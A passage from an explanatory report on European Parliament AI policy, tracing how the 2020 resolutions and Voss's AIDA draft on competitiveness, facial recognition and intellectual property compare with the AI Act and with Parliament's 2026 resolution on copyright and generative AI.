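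Voss and his group, the EPP, saw competitiveness as a condition for protecting European values. He thought countries without a strong AI industry would end up using technology built to others' standards. In his draft, he noted that Chinese nationals led three major international standards bodies and that China had standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries. He also argued that Europe's wages and welfare systems depended on its ability to compete. According to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022), he warned in the May 2022 plenary debate that an EU without leadership in AI would accept "the status of digital colonies".

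To support his concern, Voss cited private AI investment in 2018 of EUR 3.4 billion in the EU, compared with EUR 31 billion in the US and EUR 21 billion in China. He added that only four of the world's 100 leading AI companies were based in the EU and that 7 percent of EU companies used AI. His draft also predicted that AI would add more than EUR 11 billion to the global economy by 2030, but it compared this to China's entire GDP, so he must have meant trillion.

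The figures show that the EU was behind, but not that strict rules were the cause. The draft also attributes the lag to a shortage of skilled workers, low research spending, poor digital infrastructure and a fragmented market. More lenient ethical rules would not have solved those problems. Voss complained more specifically that data protection law left developers uncertain about what data they could use and slowed medical research.

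Both sides thought that ethical rules could be good for business. According to paragraph 5 of the 2020 resolution, a framework based on EU values would give the EU a "unique competitive advantage". *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), from Parliament's research service, had similarly argued that common EU legislation could boost the internal market and give the EU a strategic advantage. Voss considered regulation the one area where the EU was ahead. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about priorities and about how much protection the EU economy could sustain.

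AIDA softened its assessment of the EU's position. Paragraph 101 of the draft had concluded that the EU was "currently on the losing side", whereas the European Parliament's summary of the adopted resolution said that the EU had "so far lagged behind". Parliament also kept Voss's concern that undemocratic actors might set future technical standards.

### Facial recognition and citizen scoring

In 2020, the Left group, then called GUE/NGL, proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces until the risks had been eliminated. Parliament rejected the amendment, according to Agence Europe. Members instead chose the less strict approach in Article 12 of the draft regulation, which allows public authorities to use remote identification if they disclose it and limit its purpose, location and duration. Paragraph 65 of the resolution adds judicial review and democratic scrutiny.

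A year later the majority had shifted. In October 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law that called for a moratorium on facial recognition for law enforcement. MaltaToday's *EPP refuses call to ban public facial recognition systems for policing* reported 377 votes in favour, mainly from the S&D, Renew, the Greens and the Left. The EPP refused to support it.

Voss finished his AIDA draft less than four weeks after that vote. He complained that many policymakers argued for categorical bans without enough analysis, and he recommended real-time facial recognition "in select locations" to prevent and investigate serious crimes. This contradicted Parliament's latest position but was close to what it had accepted in 2020. He went further by calling biometric technology potentially "highly appropriate and beneficial", with examples ranging from identifying trafficking victims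 to penalising illegal parking. Using it for parking offences would be hard to reconcile with Article 12, which required a substantial public interest.

In paragraphs 87 to 89, the final AIDA report recognises that biometric systems have beneficial uses but warns about their use for mass surveillance. It also rejects citizen scoring, in which authorities rank people by their behaviour, as contrary to European values. Voss's draft had already done so, though it referred to "unrestricted" scoring on a large scale.

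The argument continued when Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act in June 2023. Members rejected the EPP's proposed exceptions to a ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces, Euronews reported. National governments also wanted exceptions, and the final Act includes some. Police may use real-time identification to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They generally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. These rules restrict the police more than Article 12 of the 2020 draft would have, but less than Parliament's negotiating position.

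### What reached the AI Act

The clearest evidence of the 2020 resolution's influence is still the recital in the Commission's AI Act proposal that credits Parliament's request. The final Act keeps the acknowledgement and cites the resolution in a footnote. The recital shows that the Commission took account of the request when it wrote the proposal, but it doesn't identify any provision that the Commission took from Parliament's draft.

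Like the 2020 draft, the Act requires human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and documentation for high-risk systems, and its high-risk list includes recruitment, student assessment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Many of the similarities probably have older origins. The expert group's 2019 guidelines, which paragraph 137 of the resolution closely follows, already listed human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and non-discrimination as requirements. The cumulative test of sector and use came from the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. The Commission dropped that test in its proposal, so on this point the Act is further from Parliament's draft than the White Paper was.

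The Commission also left out the certificate of ethical compliance. Providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses assess their own products, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. National authorities supervise the market but don't approve each system in advance. The Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes and excludes military systems, which were on Parliament's 2020 list. In other respects the Act is tougher. It bans some practices, including social scoring, and allows fines of up to EUR 35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also covers general-purpose AI models, which neither the 2020 draft nor the Commission's original proposal regulated separately.

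Parliament's 2023 amendments brought back some ideas from its 2020 resolution that the Commission's proposal had left out. In Recital 40 of the 2020 draft, Parliament wanted public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk AI for important decisions. The final Act requires such assessments from public bodies and some private companies. It also classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, as Parliament had in 2020. People can complain to a national authority about suspected breaches, as they could have under Article 18 of the 2020 draft. The 2020 resolution is more likely to have influenced these additions than the general principles, because Parliament had asked for the additions before and could now amend the law. But campaign groups were making similar demands, so the resolution may not have been the source.

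AIDA's influence is harder to establish. Its report came a year after the Commission's proposal, which already used risk categories, self-assessment and CE marking, so on these points AIDA could only endorse or criticise what the Commission had written. In his draft, for example, Voss asked lawmakers to reconsider the requirement that training data be "complete and free of errors". The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

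AIDA's influence is more plausible in the definition of AI. The Commission originally defined AI by reference to a list of programming techniques, but the final Act's definition closely follows the OECD's, as AIDA recommended. Parliament's lead negotiators, Tudorache and Benifei, had been AIDA members and knew its position. But national governments also wanted to change the Commission's definition, and the OECD updated its own during the negotiations. AIDA may therefore have prepared Parliament for the change without causing it.

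The bans in the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's duties on listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were originally to start on 2 August 2026, and those on high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

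## Intellectual property: authorship, patents and training data

Intellectual property law determines who owns what an AI system produces and what a developer may copy to build it. Parliament complained that neither the White Paper on AI nor the data strategy, both published by the Commission in February 2020, dealt with the subject. According to Parliament's summary of Séjourné's resolution, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), members wanted the Commission to assess patents, trademarks, designs, copyright, databases, software and trade secrets. As an own-initiative (INI) text, the resolution mostly sets out principles.

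### Who owns what AI produces

The resolution's main distinction is between works that people make with the help of AI and works that AI generates. If a composer asks a program for twenty basslines, picks one, rewrites it and builds a song around it, she is the author and has ordinary copyright in the song. An amendment from Parliament's Culture Committee, republished by Parltrack, stated the principle that when AI is only a tool, the existing rules apply "without consideration to the intervention of the AI".

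Under paragraph 15 of the resolution, works that software produces without a person making the creative choices "might not be eligible for copyright protection", because EU copyright depends on originality, which is linked to a natural person. For example, if a shop's software generates background music and nobody chooses the notes, the music might have no copyright, and a rival shop could then copy it for free.

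Paragraph 15 is more favourable to inventions, stating that "technical creations generated by AI technology must be protected" by intellectual property law. If a system designed a better antenna, members wanted someone to be able to protect the design, even if the system had worked as independently as the one in the shop. Inventions are treated differently because copyright protects personal expression, while patents reward useful technical advances. But members left open who would count as the antenna's inventor.

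Parliament was clearer that an AI system could not own the work. It rejected legal personality for AI, which would have let a system hold rights in its own name, because that might discourage human creators. Only "natural or legal persons" who had created a work lawfully were to own rights in it. Legal persons include companies, so a record label could own the rights as well as a composer. The law firm Wiggin reported in *European Parliament adopts report on Artificial Intelligence and intellectual property rights* that ownership would be reserved for "humans", which is too narrow.

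Ownership also required the copyright holder's permission for any protected material used, unless a copyright exception applied. Read literally, this condition might deny rights to someone who had used a program in good faith if the program's developer had copied recordings illegally years earlier. Parliament did not say how a user could find out about such copying.

The resolution also says that software cannot replace case-by-case human review in granting intellectual property rights or deciding who is liable for infringement. The International Trademark Association (INTA) had lobbied for this, and its *IP Rights and AI* (2020) predicted a "strong chance" that the Commission would take INTA's amendments into account in the coming AI law. The AI Act does not list trademark or patent registration among its high-risk uses.

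### Patents, secrets and data in 2020

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. This condition is awkward for AI developers, who may be unable to explain how a complex model reaches its results. An amendment in Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)* raised this problem and noted that reverse engineering, in which a competitor takes a product apart to learn how it works, is an exception to trade secret protection. Trade secrecy may therefore offer too little protection to developers who avoid patents because they would have to disclose too much.

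Parliament asked in fairly general terms for safeguards in the patent system and for protection of European companies against "abusive litigation tactics". It also wanted the Commission to assess how well trade secret law suited AI. It did not propose a new type of patent or a new right for AI developers.

Séjourné was keen on data sharing. In his explanatory statement, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020), he recommended licensing agreements for industrial data in the short term. In the medium term he looked to the Commission's planned rules on common European data areas, especially for sensitive databases such as those in health.

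Copyrighted works are a harder case because their owners often don't want to share them. The 2019 copyright directive, for which Voss had been Parliament's rapporteur, already contained a compromise. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. For works online, the opt-out can be a machine-readable notice on the website.

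Members of the Culture Committee were already arguing about this compromise in their 2020 amendments. One amendment noted that developers must have lawful access to the works and that owners may opt out. Another called for fewer barriers to text and data mining, on the grounds that more training data would reduce bias. The Legal Affairs Committee also anticipated the problem of payment, but did not propose a way to pay creators. Its report, as summarised by the European Parliament, warned that AI could make rights hard to trace and prevent creators "whose original work is used to power such technologies" from being fairly paid.

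### AIDA's turn to patents

AIDA approached intellectual property as part of its concern with competitiveness. In paragraphs 71 to 73 of its final report, the committee worried that European firms held a small share of AI patents and that small firms made little use of intellectual property protection. Voss had complained in his draft that the EU was failing to commercialise its inventions, although its researchers produced many widely cited papers on AI.

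Patent law may not be the main reason EU firms file fewer patents than US firms. According to Voss's own figures, US software and computer services firms spent EUR 100 billion on research and development in 2019, compared with EUR 12.5 billion in the EU. With an eighth of the spending, EU firms would probably file fewer patents under any rules.

In paragraph 116 of his draft, Voss called existing intellectual property laws "mostly future-proof" and described patents as a reward for developing and publishing inventions. He suggested some adjustments, including open source elements and new forms of patent licensing for regions and projects that could not otherwise afford the tools. AIDA kept these ideas in paragraph 140 of the final report.

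In the previous paragraph, Voss had argued that transparency duties should be balanced against companies' interest in keeping trade secrets. The two positions are in tension, because a company must disclose an invention to patent it but keep it confidential to protect it as a trade secret. The draft gave a start-up with a cheaper way to train models little reason to choose a patent over secrecy.

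At the end of paragraph 116 of the draft, Voss wrote that the EU would also have to settle whether an AI system could itself own intellectual property. Parliament had answered that question a year earlier, when it rejected legal personality for AI and reserved ownership for natural and legal persons. The draft doesn't explain why that answer needed to be reconsidered. The question also fits badly with paragraph 12, in which Voss called AI "not more than a tool", since a tool can't own property.

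AIDA dropped the question from its final report, which left Parliament's 2020 answer in place. Members also strengthened the passage about tools by adding, in paragraph 15 of the final text, that AI systems "do not have 'intelligence' in a human sense".

The larger gap in Voss's proposal was copyright. Paragraph 116 is about patents and does not mention authors, the text-and-data-mining exception or payment for works used in training. The draft's preamble cites the EU's data protection regulation and a directive on digital content contracts, but not the copyright directive that Voss had steered through Parliament. Timing is one explanation, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, six months after Parliament adopted the AIDA report. But it only partly excuses the committee, because JURI had warned about creators' pay in 2020.

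### Copyright in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no copyright duties for AI models either. Parliament added a transparency duty in its 2023 amendments, after generative AI, which produces text, images or music, had become a commercial product. The final Act places two duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains both.

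Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must identify and respect opt-outs. Recital 105 adds that a provider needs permission from owners who have opted out before mining their works. Under Article 53(1)(d), the provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

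The template requires less disclosure than many creators would like. A provider has to name its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, and list the top 10 percent of the domains it took material from. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large provider scraped 200,000 domains, it would list 20,000, and a photographer's website that ranked 30,000th would not appear. The photographer could ask the provider whether it had used the site, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer such requests.

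She could not tell even from an entry on the list which photographs the provider had copied, and neither duty entitles her to payment. If she had not opted out, the provider could argue that the text-and-data-mining exception allowed it to use the photographs without paying her.

### Parliament's 2026 resolution

On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a second own-initiative resolution on intellectual property and AI, with Voss as rapporteur. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. That was 74 percent of the votes cast in favour, compared with 89 percent for Séjourné's resolution. The full text, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), cites the 2020 resolution in its preamble but does not cite the AIDA report, which Voss also wrote.

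Voss called intellectual property law "mostly future-proof" in 2021, but paragraph 2 now describes copyright law as "insufficient" for licensing works to generative AI and calls for an additional legal framework. Members disagreed about whether new law was necessary. Paragraph 15 asks the Commission to urgently assess the existing rules "without presupposing the need for legislative revision", which looks like a concession to the doubters.

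The boldest demand, in paragraph 24, is that courts should presume a provider used the protected works if it has not fully met the transparency obligations. The provider would then have to show otherwise, and our photographer would no longer need to prove what was in a data set she had never seen. If she won, the provider would also pay her reasonable legal costs. Like the presumption of fault in Voss's 2020 liability scheme, this would move the burden of proof to the party that has the information.

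It is less clear how much the provider would have to disclose. Recital Y calls for an itemised list of every protected work used for training and states that this information is not a trade secret. But paragraph 12, which contains the actual request to the Commission, calls for a balance between transparency and the protection of trade secrets.

Members wanted creators to be paid through voluntary licences, including collective ones negotiated sector by sector. In paragraph 21, they also asked the Commission to look for a way to pay creators for past uses, but rejected a global licence that AI companies could buy for a flat fee, because works differ in value. However, a flat fee would be simpler, and individual negotiations could be slow and expensive when a data set contains millions of works.

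The resolution keeps the opt-out for training and proposes that the European Union Intellectual Property Office, which registers EU trademarks and designs, manage a central list of opt-outs. It is stricter about what happens after training. Many chatbots answer questions by searching for current articles and writing a response from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Paragraph 6 would allow such uses only with the rights holder's express consent. Members were especially worried about news publishers, who may lose readers to chatbot summaries, and asked the Commission to consider making AI providers compensate them.

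The copyright law that applies normally depends on where the copying takes place, so a company might train its model outside the EU to avoid EU rules. Under paragraph 16, EU copyright law would apply to any model offered on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and models that did not comply would be barred from that market.

| Subject | 2020 resolution | 2026 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Works made by AI alone | "Might not be eligible" for copyright | Should remain ineligible, with a clear public domain status |
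| Inventions made by AI | Must be protected | Not covered |
| Legal personality for AI | Rejected | Not discussed |
| Use of protected works | Permission needed unless an exception applies | Opt-out for training, consent for later uses |
| Payment of creators | A concern, with no payment scheme | Licensing market, and a search for ways to pay for past uses |
| Deepfakes | Raised as an intellectual property problem | Measures to protect the people imitated |

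The two texts agree most closely on human authorship. In 2020 Parliament said that AI-generated works "might not be eligible" for copyright, and in 2026 it clearly rejected protection for them, so the shop's background music would be free for anyone to use. Both resolutions also call for safeguards when AI helps to enforce intellectual property rights. They differ most in whom Parliament was trying to help. Séjourné's resolution asked for balanced protection "for the benefit of European AI developers" while defending human creators. The 2026 text still mentions competitiveness, but most of its requests would give creators and publishers more power over those developers.

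### The Commission, the Court and the member states

In its reply, the Commission welcomed the resolution but did not promise a law. It said it would "explore the need for adjustments" and was preparing a review of the 2019 directive. It came closest to Parliament's position on opt-outs, where it was finishing a study of a central registry that could recognise works by their digital fingerprints. It answered the call for a presumption of use mainly by describing the existing template, and it did not respond to the proposed ban on models trained in breach of EU copyright. In September 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on copyright and AI. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that it would run until 3 November.

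Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, in a case that could settle part of the argument over AI and copyright. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. He discussed them anyway and found that training involves copying protected works. He appears to accept that the text-and-data-mining exception covers training, since he saw no unreasonable prejudice to rights holders. He treated retrieval-augmented generation separately, as an online use of press publications to which publishers' rights can apply.

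The advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges agree with him, creators who have not opted out will have little claim to payment for training under current law, and Parliament's case for changing the law will become more important. Parliament's position on retrieval would be closer to existing law, at least for the press.

Germany and ten other member states also called for new copyright rules in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). According to Schlinger's *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (2026), Parliament's Culture and Education Committee adopted recommendations on 1 December for the Commission's planned AI strategy for the cultural sector, with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions. The committee wanted the strategy to put human creativity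 first.
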